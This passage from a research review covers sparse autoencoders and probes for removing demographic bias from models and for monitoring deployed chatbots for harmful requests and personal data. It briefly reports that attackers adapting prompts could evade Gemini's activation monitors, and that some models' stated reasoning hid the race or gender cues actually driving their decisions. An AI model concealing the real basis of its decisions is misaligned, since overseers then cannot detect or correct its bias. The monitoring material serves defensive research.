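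*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss of accuracy when the task itself was correlated with gender. CLIP had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy was measured by the AUROC for the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour. Bias was measured by the KL divergence between the gender balance of the search results and that of the whole collection, which is zero when the two match. Zeroing gender features and using the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced the divergence from 0.114 to 0.061, but the AUROC fell from 0.755 to 0.528, barely above chance.

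An alternative from Bărbălau and colleagues combines the encoder weights of the selected features into one gender direction and removes only that direction from the activation. With an adjustment to protect accuracy, it kept the AUROC at 0.752 and reduced the divergence to 0.079. A method that finds the direction from text prompts, without an SAE, reduced the divergence to 0.071. BendVLM reduced it to 0.019 alone and to 0.010, the best result, when combined with the SAE method. Bărbălau and colleagues warn that reducing one bias can strengthen another, but they did not test for this.

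Other methods work on the directions themselves. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) treats bias as spread over many dimensions, so it learns several directions and removes them all. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a method that does not require anyone to name the bias, an advantage it shares with SHIFT. The method outperformed earlier ones on a benchmark with several shortcuts at once.

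### Speaking tests: is the cue used at all?

Before removing a cue, an engineer should check whether the model uses it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) does this for two systems that grade spoken English. One processes a transcript using the language model BERT, and the other also processes the recording using the speech model Whisper.

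For each attribute, such as being a woman or a native speaker of Dutch, they trained a linear probe and compared its direction in activation space with the gradient of the predicted score. Their sensitivity measure is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two. Moving along the probe's direction raises the score if the measure is below 1, reduces it if the measure is above 1, and has no effect if the measure is exactly 1.

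A probe's accuracy in identifying a speaker's attribute was a poor guide to how much that attribute influenced the grader. At one layer of the Whisper grader, a probe identified the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy, but the sensitivity was 1.02. At the last hidden layer of the BERT grader, a probe identified Dutch speakers with only 66% accuracy, and the sensitivity was 0.52.

The team repeated the analysis with probes trained on SAE features, using the decoder to convert each probe's direction back into activation space. The attributes became easier to detect, but their measured influence usually shrank. For Dutch speakers at that BERT layer, the sensitivity moved from 0.52 to 0.92, so an auditor using the SAE would have seen almost no influence.

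The SAE direction might be more accurate than the original. Dutch speakers in the data scored 0.82 points higher than the others on a six-point scale, so the original direction may partly represent good English. However, the measured influence of reaching at least level A2 in English, which *should* affect the score, also weakened, from 0.46 to 0.67. This supports Labroo and colleagues' explanation that an SAE learns to reconstruct activations and isn't trained to preserve the directions that matter to the score. For Dutch speakers, the distortion was worst in this layer, which has only 20 dimensions. In a Whisper layer with 2,048 dimensions, the sensitivity for Dutch speakers stayed at 0.96, but the sensitivity for level A2 still weakened, from 0.83 to 0.95.

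### Can a person tell which features are irrelevant?

SHIFT depends on a person recognising irrelevant features. In the biographies experiment, choosing features by hand gave the same profession accuracy as choosing them with the balanced data, and a better result for the worst group. On a scale from 0 to 100, volunteers rated the interpretability of important features in this task at 81.5 on average, and that of important neurons at 36.0.

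The people who chose the features had also designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the unwanted cue. SHIFT is meant to work without this knowledge. A harder test would give the 67 features to people who knew only that the classifier was supposed to identify professions.

A feature's label can omit the unwanted cue entirely. One of the formatting features in *SteerRM* has the automatic label "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", which sounds relevant to answer quality. But the text that activates it most strongly shows that it responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type in Markdown. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that human raters make similar mistakes, often labelling a feature by the subject of its passages and overlooking a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

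Even an accurate label isn't always enough to decide whether to remove a feature, because a relevant feature can also be a proxy for the unwanted cue. Suppose a feature is active on mentions of midwifery. Most people would keep it because it is evidence of a person's profession, but nearly all midwives are women, so the classifier could also use it to infer gender. The label doesn't show how much of the feature's influence comes from profession and how much from gender.

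Other features mix the unwanted cue with information the task needs. An and colleagues found one that responded to both women and a hairstyle, and another that combined "male" with "practice". Removing the first from a hairstyle classifier would make it less accurate, but keeping it would preserve the bias. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes one way this mixing happens, which is that an SAE with too few features tends to merge concepts that are correlated in its training data. Someone removing a spurious correlation most needs to separate those same concepts.

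Whether a feature is relevant can even differ between models that share it. Sun and colleagues found formatting features in one reward model and removed the same features from another, called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on the hard version of the test rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy when formatting was equal fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. The researchers suggest that Tulu also used these features to judge how clear or well organised an answer was.

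These mistakes would be easy to catch with examples that separate the cue from the task. A few dozen biographies of male nurses and female professors would be enough to reveal a classifier that gets three quarters of them wrong. But SHIFT is most useful when engineers have no such examples, so they can't directly check whether the repair worked.

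## Can features make a language model treat people more fairly?

A language model can be biased in more ways than a classifier. It may give stereotyped answers, such as assuming a nurse is a woman. It may make unequal decisions about people, such as choosing to interview only one of two applicants whose CVs are identical except for the name. Its activations may also contain demographic information, such as the sex a name suggests. This information does not necessarily harm anyone, and the model needs it to choose the right pronouns in a translation.

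Removing demographic information from a model can leave unequal decisions unchanged. Suppose a hiring model represents each applicant with two numbers: sex, which is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and expertise, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model selects everyone with an expertise score of at least 5 for interview. An earlier layer scores men slightly higher, so the same CV gets 5.1 under the name David and 4.9 under the name Sarah. If an engineer sets the first number to zero for everyone, a probe can no longer do much better than chance at telling men from women, because expertise scores vary far more between applicants than between the sexes. But David still gets an interview and Sarah doesn't, because their expertise scores haven't changed.

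Real models may work somewhat like this. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering with a direction for expertise noticeably changed hiring decisions in every model tested. So to find out whether an edit has made a model fairer, an engineer has to measure the model's answers and decisions, not just check whether a probe can still detect race or sex.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

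Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) studied stereotyped answers using 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The features' labels related to age, gender, discrimination, disability, politics or neutrality. The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias. A typical question describes an old and a young person and asks which of them was forgetful. Often the text doesn't say, so a model that picks the old person is relying on a stereotype.

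Durmus and colleagues (2024) steered with each of 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on general and medical knowledge changed little between −5 and 5 for any of the features, but fell sharply beyond that range. The appendix gives an example of excessive steering. With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 12, the model responded to an unfinished sentence about a nurse by discussing men who teach in elementary schools.

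Within the safe range, steering changed the answers, but not always the intended ones:

| Feature | Change in strength | Effect on the intended subject | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias up 10% | Age bias up 13% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | −5 to 5 | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% | Not reported |

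The anti-abortion feature had a larger effect on answers about immigration than the immigration feature did. The gender feature affected age bias even though it isn't necessarily active on text about age. Anthropic concludes that the contexts in which a feature is active do not reliably predict its effect on the output.

The most promising features were "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", which don't relate to any particular group. Amplifying either one tended to reduce bias in all nine categories. Amplifying "multiple perspectives and balance" at a strength of 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without changing the number of BBQ questions the model answered correctly. Amplifying the neutrality feature slightly reduced that number.

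These features may have done little more than an instruction to be impartial would. Durmus and colleagues compared steering with prompting only on political questions, where they found no clear winner and both methods had side effects. Telling the model to hold generally anti-abortion views led it to choose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when it was told to support abortion rights. This is not very surprising, since the prompts asked the model to play a person with political opinions, and opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together.

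### Later work on stereotypes

Anthropic chose features by their labels, whereas *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) recorded which features were active while Gemma 2 2B answered questions and amplified those that correlated best with correct answers. On BBQ questions that don't contain enough information, this raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.0%, compared with 62.4% for a steering method based on difference-in-means directions. On questions that do contain the answer, the two methods raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.5% and 76.3% respectively.

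It is doubtful that this made the model less prejudiced. Cho and colleagues also tried features chosen on MMLU, a general knowledge test. These raised accuracy on the unanswerable BBQ questions from 59.1% to 64.0%, while features chosen on those questions themselves raised it only to 62.1%. At least part of the improvement probably comes from the model handling multiple-choice questions better. The MMLU features also slightly reduced accuracy on the answerable questions, as would be expected if the model had simply become more likely to choose "can't tell".

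In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes about jobs and still recognise the race or gender a name suggests. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of names and jobs and had it label each item with a race or a gender. For names, they counted correct labels. A job has no correct race or gender, so for jobs they used KL divergence to measure how far the model's labels were from an even split.

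They then ablated up to 100 features per layer, chosen in different ways. Attribution selects features that influence the model's answer, while correlation selects features that are active when a particular group is present. The table shows four of the results.

| Features ablated | Change in job stereotypes | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender features from the names task, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
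| Race features from the names task, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race features chosen by both methods | Up by more than 95% in the worst case | Little change |
| Race features from the jobs task, by correlation | Little change | −14.5% |

The first two rows show that an edit can reduce stereotyping while leaving demographic knowledge almost intact. The edit in the last row made the model worse at recognising names and hardly reduced stereotyping.

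The most influential features responded mainly to formal, technical or academic language, not to mentions of race or gender. An engineer who searched the dictionary for features labelled "race" would have missed them. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with certain groups.

Averages can also hide harm to particular groups of workers. Ablating the race features reduced stereotyping for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters. Choosing features by attribution worked for race and gender but failed when the model had to guess the education a job requires. Ablating those features made the guesses 75.5% more skewed, because the model answered "Bachelor's" for almost every job. Ablating features chosen by correlation reduced the skew by about 31%.

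An even split is a questionable target, because a model that labelled jobs at random would also achieve it. The accuracy on names suggests that the better edits did not break the model. But the results do not show that the edited model would make fairer decisions about people, since nobody needs a model to label "engineer" with a race.

The 2024 workshop paper *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs* argues that SAEs can find and reduce gender bias without retraining or special datasets. No one seems to have published a replication of it, or of Anthropic's study, on the leading models of 2026. Later experiments have mostly used small open models from 2024, for which anyone can download SAEs.

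### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied bias in decisions rather than stereotypes. They first looked for features that predict a patient's race by running hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each summary and trained a probe to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

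In both models, the feature that best predicted a patient's race was one for African American identity. On its own, it separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. In the clinical notes, it was active on "Black" and "African American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it was also active on mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police.

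Published labels would not have revealed this, because they are based on general text. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to replacement heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels based on the clinical notes.

To see whether the race feature affected the output, the researchers amplified it while two models read summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying features for white identity changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 points in the larger one. The models also had to explain their answers, and none of the explanations mentioned race as a reason.

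This is disturbing, but it doesn't quite show that the models associate Black patients with belligerence. The feature is also active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so amplifying it may suggest violence directly. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the steering strength partly by how often it made the model answer yes. In a later experiment, they ran a cleaner test by writing the patient's race into the note and leaving the activations unchanged.

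First, they tried to reduce bias on a simple task. They asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, and counted how many of 500 invented patients were Black. They compared ablating the race feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Race feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
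| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction in all three cases. But ablating also discarded the reconstruction error, which may account for some of the change.

The realistic tasks used real hospital notes and written medical cases. The model had to say whether a patient was at risk of one of the three conditions, or whether a patient in pain should receive medication. Each case came in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the two versions in the model's log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". The difference ranged from 0.15 to 0.51 for the three conditions. If the model gave a white patient a 50% chance, a difference of 0.15 would raise that to 54% for an otherwise identical Black patient, and 0.51 would raise it to 62%. On pain medication, the smaller model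 favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

This time, Ahsan and Wallace ablated every race-related feature they could find, seven in one model and nine in the other. The bias did not change in three of the five tests, and in the other two it fell by only 0.03 and 0.05. Ablating race features in five layers at once didn't help either. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the bias in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer yes for white patients.

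The contrast with the simple task makes sense, because inventing a patient requires the model to choose a race and write it down, and a single feature can control that choice. In a hospital note, race is one or two words among several hundred, and the answer depends on many clinical details. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is then spread over many features and mixed with medical concepts. Removing those features could make the model's medical answers less accurate, and someone would have to decide whether each feature was really a proxy for race.

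*Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026), a paper from the ACL student workshop, reports the same trouble with individual features for a bias unrelated to demographics. It tested whether Google's medical model MedGemma-27B changes its answer when given a wrong hint. On 135 of 1,273 exam questions, the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to a wrong answer when told that most of its colleagues favoured it.

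Ablating the features most changed by the hint corrected none of these 135 answers. Subtracting the average change in the whole activation at one layer corrected 21.9%, and the model still answered 91.2% of the questions correctly when there was no hint. Using separate directions for two groups of prompts corrected 29.2%, but accuracy without the hint fell to 73.0%, which the researchers consider too large a loss for clinical use. Even these results may overstate the benefit, since the researchers computed the average change from the same 135 cases.

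Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz think the ablation failed because the features that carry the bias change from layer to layer, with only 33% of the top 100 shared between two neighbouring layers. That overlap is hard to interpret, because SAEs trained on different layers learn separate dictionaries, so features with the same number need not mean the same thing. They may also have ablated too few features, or the SAE may have had none for this kind of deference. They did not test an instruction to ignore the hint.

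### Hiring decisions

The method that has worked best against unequal decisions doesn't use an SAE. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whom to interview, using CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. Earlier studies had found that telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias in such tests, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short, simple prompts.

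They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, the models began to favour Black applicants over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

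The bias was also hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed it, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning for these decisions never mentioned race or gender, so reading it didn't help to detect the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They computed one difference-in-means direction for race, from examples with white and Black applicants, and another for gender, and rescaled each to get a direction u of length one. The examples came from an artificial dataset of short scenarios, not from the CVs in the test. At every layer and every token, the edit for each direction is

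v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If white applicants average 3 along the race direction and Black applicants average 1, b is 2. Applicants at 2.6 and 0.9 both move to 2, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. Moving everyone to the midpoint instead of zero matters because zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. Setting the directions to zero badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

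The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. MMLU scores fell by less than half a point in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small, by 1.1 points in Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. When the models were already unbiased, their average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names. Some CVs mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, and others mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit mostly removed this preference, although the researchers had derived the race direction from scenarios that had nothing to do with colleges. This is encouraging because deleting names from CVs would not have removed the preference.

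Engineers therefore don't need SAEs to reduce a known bias between groups they can label. Race and sex are among the first attributes anyone would check, and making labelled examples takes little more than changing the names. Avoiding the need for labels may not be a strong reason to use SAEs either. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that finds a gender direction without labelled data and uses it to reduce gender bias.

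The hiring study did not test SAE features, so it does not show that they would have done worse. Its success is also not directly comparable with the failure on clinical notes, because the hiring edit acted on every layer, while the clinical edit removed a few features from one layer, or at most five, of much smaller models. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of direction to the same layers of the same model and test them on the same decisions.

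The direction of hiring bias also varies between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. The newer models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

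An edit that always pushes a model towards one group could therefore correct one model and make another worse. Moving everyone to the midpoint avoids this problem. The GPT-5.4-mini result is encouraging, but the audit's prompts were short and contained only basic facts about the job. Karvonen and Marks found that models can look fair with prompts like these and become biased when the prompt contains more detail.

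### Use in products

No deployed product is publicly known to use SAE edits for fairness, though a company could do so without announcing it. Northeastern University, where Ahsan and Wallace did the clinical study, says researchers hope doctors will one day use an SAE to spot bias. An and colleagues present their work on models that combine images and text as groundwork for future auditing tools. Anthropic warned in 2024 that steered models would need careful evaluation before deployment.

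## Do features monitor a running system better than simpler probes?

An engineer can also monitor a model's activations without editing them. A company that runs a chatbot may want to know when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, or to catch a customer's home address before it reaches another firm's servers. Either an SAE feature for the relevant concept or a linear probe could detect these cases. The SAE's ability to reveal things nobody thought to look for matters less here, since the company already knows what it wants to detect.

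### How an activation monitor works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built monitors for requests that could help with a cyberattack. The basic method has five steps:

1. Collect messages and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at a middle layer.
3. Train a probe to predict the labels from the activations.
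4. Use separate data to choose the score above which the monitor raises an alarm.
5. Once the model is in use, run the probe on the activations it computes for each new message.

A linear probe gives each token the score w·h + b, where h is the token's activation and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The monitor has to combine the scores of all the tokens in a message. Suppose a 1,000-token message contains ten consecutive tokens about malware, which score 4, while all the others score −1. The average is −0.95, so a monitor that averages would miss the malware. Taking the highest score gives 4, but then a single misjudged token can cause a false alarm. A compromise is to take the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. The malware passage still scores 4, while one stray token at 4 among neighbours at −1 scores only −0.5.

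The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works in a similar way, except that it also learns which tokens to weight most. Earlier designs trained on short messages failed on long ones. The new designs did much better on long messages, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

False alarms are a serious problem because harmful messages are rare. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. A monitor with a high AUROC can still have this problem, because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, not just those strict enough for a company to use.

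An alternative is to have a language model read every message, but this could double the cost of running the system if that model is as capable as the one it monitors. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. The best probes did about as well as monitors based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Kramár and colleagues put the probes' cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

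A probe can also work with a language model in a cascade. The probe clears messages with low scores, flags those with high scores, and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. One cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. This research informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. All the probe designs in the paper read raw activations rather than SAE features.

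### What an SAE changes

An SAE probe first converts the activation into feature strengths and then trains the classifier on those:

raw-activation probe: score = w·h + b

SAE probe: score = v·z + c, where z = f(h)

The encoder f computes z from h, so the features can't contain any information about the message that the raw activation lacks, and they usually contain less. An SAE probe can do better only if the features make the right pattern easier to learn. It might then need fewer training examples, tolerate more mislabeled ones, or stay more accurate on new kinds of message. A person can also read the labels of the features the probe relies on.

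Running an SAE adds little to the computation the model already does. A linear probe on a Llama 3.1 8B activation needs 4,096 multiplications per token, one for each number in the activation. Encoding the same activation with a 32,768-feature SAE takes about 134 million, which is under 2% of the roughly eight billion the model itself performs. A JumpReLU SAE can skip the features that a probe on its features doesn't use, but a TopK SAE has to compute them all to find the strongest. Training the SAE takes more computation than running it.

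### Tests on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with raw-activation probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They used the activation of the last token in each text, mainly from Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For the raw-activation probes, they used five methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

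The team tested whether SAE probes are worth adding to an engineer's options. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best method, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced, correctly labelled data, an SAE probe came out best on 14 of the 113 tasks. Yet including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance, so the SAE probes chosen on validation data did worse, on average, than the methods they replaced.

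The team expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, where a probe is more likely to learn the wrong pattern. They tested four:

| Condition | What changed | Benefit from SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Only 2 to 1,024 training examples | None on average |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples were positive | None on average |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels were wrong | None on average |
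| Covariate shift | Test texts differed from training texts, for example in language | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the failures on shifted data, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The label did not indicate this limitation. On three tasks, the team also had a language model rank the features by how relevant their labels sounded, much as SHIFT does with human judges. Dropping the lower-ranked features raised the AUROC by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

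Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than raw-activation probes when both could use every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. The SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% of the tasks, but only the SAE probes had access to the whole text. When the team added attention probes, which combine every token's raw activation using learned weights, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

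Anthropic's own baseline also covered the whole text, taking the highest value of each number in the raw activations. This works poorly because a single number in an activation rarely means much by itself. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team calls its results "substantially more negative" than those it published a few months earlier.

Features did help to find mistakes in the data. One feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences was also active on many that CoLA, a standard collection of example sentences, labels as grammatical. Most of these were in fact ungrammatical. On mislabelled sentences, the feature did better than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The two had about the same overall accuracy, so the feature must have done worse on correctly labelled sentences. The logistic regression also revealed that some labels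 were wrong.

### Three results in favour of SAEs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion on tasks closer to real monitoring: detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages. They summed each feature's strength over all the tokens in a message and recorded 1 if the total exceeded 1, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these values for all the features.

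In the toxicity tests, the SAE features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm).

However, the raw-activation probe used only the last token, while the SAE probe used the whole message. If an insult comes early in a long message, the last token's activation may contain little trace of it. Kantamneni and colleagues, who corrected the same imbalance with attention probes, raise it as an objection to this study.

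Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the way tokens are combined cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both studies examined it. Gallifant and colleagues think their use of every feature, instead of a selected few, may also have helped. But this advantage may not hold across languages. When they averaged over different training and test languages, small sets of selected features did better than the full set. A fair test would use the same model, data, tokens and classifier for both kinds of probe.

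*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) also lacks the right baseline. The study used SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to train classifiers to tell buggy Java functions from corrected versions. The best F1 scores on three collections of bugs were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67, which beat classifiers based on word counts and three small language models fine-tuned for the task.

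The study does not compare the features with a probe on the same models' raw activations, so the accuracy may come from GPT-2's and Gemma's own representations rather than from the features. The highest score also comes from the smallest collection, which has only 90 bugs, or about 180 functions. Holding back a fifth for testing leaves about 36 functions in the test set, so each error changes the accuracy by nearly three percentage points. The other 144 are little data for fine-tuning a language model, which makes this a hard test of that method.

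One example feature was most active where a function joined pieces of text into a web address. The bug was there, but correct programs also build web addresses, so the feature may not be detecting bugs.

Hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, are another natural target. A monitor could use features like those for known and unknown entities, but Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for features that favour a wrong answer over the right one. They first found the layers of Gemma 2 9B where the features of false and true answers diverged most sharply, layers 23 to 35. They then scored each feature i in those layers by

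Cᵢ = zᵢ dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here zᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its direction. The vectors u_wrong and u_correct make the model more likely to write the wrong and the right answer, respectively. A high score means the feature pushes the model towards the wrong answer, ignoring the effects of later layers. The detector was a logistic regression on the 100 highest-scoring features.

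| Detector | AUROC, same dataset as training | AUROC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 92.9% | 80.4% |
| HaloScope, raw activations | 84.4% | 78.9% |
| SAPLMA, raw activations | 79.1% | 64.3% |

HalluSAE had a large lead on familiar data but beat HaloScope by only 1.5 percentage points on new questions. HaloScope is also designed to learn from unlabelled replies, whereas HalluSAE needs training data with answers labelled right or wrong. A comparison with the same logistic regression on raw activations from the same 13 layers would be more informative, but Chen and colleagues did not include one. They tested only Gemma 2 9B and give HalluSAE's accuracy on familiar data as 82.8% in one table and 85.6% in another.

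### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of how well SAE probes recognise that a user wants to do harm. They expected a probe that used only a few features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the dangerous text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent framings of dangerous text that the probes had not seen.

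A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data well. Probes with around 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

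Part of the problem was that the SAE discards some information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error seems to contain information that helps a probe most on unfamiliar prompts. It is also possible that the model doesn't represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case it would be hard to detect with a few features even if the SAE were perfect.

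The SAE did help the team improve the dataset. One of the features that best separated the two classes was active on question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned these differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues think they might have found the differences by simpler means.

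Sam Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that experiments of this kind don't test the main claims made for SAEs. Even if every feature stood for exactly one concept, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person choose the probe's features, as in SHIFT. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a method meant to be useful in practice should work on tasks people care about. Nanda took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

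The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment and partly because of negative results on unlearning and steering and known defects of SAEs. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with debugging and exploring data, but they thought the field had invested too much in them.

Google DeepMind's later strategy favours simple methods more generally. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, advises researchers to start with methods such as prompting and probing, and to design something more complex only if those fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", and the Gemini monitors are consistent with that.

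### Personal data at Rakuten

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial product. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents and filter them out before the messages reached outside model providers. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, describes the monitor the two companies built. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the technology through a platform called Ember.

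The monitor had to miss as little personal data as possible and be cheap enough to run on every message. It also had to be trained on synthetic examples, because the companies did not want to use customers' real data. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. An SAE converts each token's activation at layer 12 into features, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses them to classify whether the token belongs to one of the four kinds of personal data.

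Goodfire compared several methods on real messages in English and Japanese. Under its strict measure, an item counted as found only if the method marked exactly the right tokens, while the looser measure required only half of them.

| Method, trained on synthetic messages | Recall on real messages |
|---|---|
| SAE probe | Highest of all the probes |
| Attention probes | Below the SAE probe |
| Ordinary raw-activation probes | Below the attention probes |
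| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal to the SAE probe on the strict measure, higher on the looser one |

SAE probes therefore coped better than other probes with the change from synthetic to real messages, whereas DeepMind found the opposite with unfamiliar prompts. Goodfire was surprised and suggests several reasons. The change in the data may have been larger than in earlier studies. Its SAE had eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, so it may have divided each concept among fewer features. Other possible reasons are that the task required a decision about every token and that much of the text was in Japanese. On English data alone, raw-activation probes did better than SAE probes in tests on synthetic messages.

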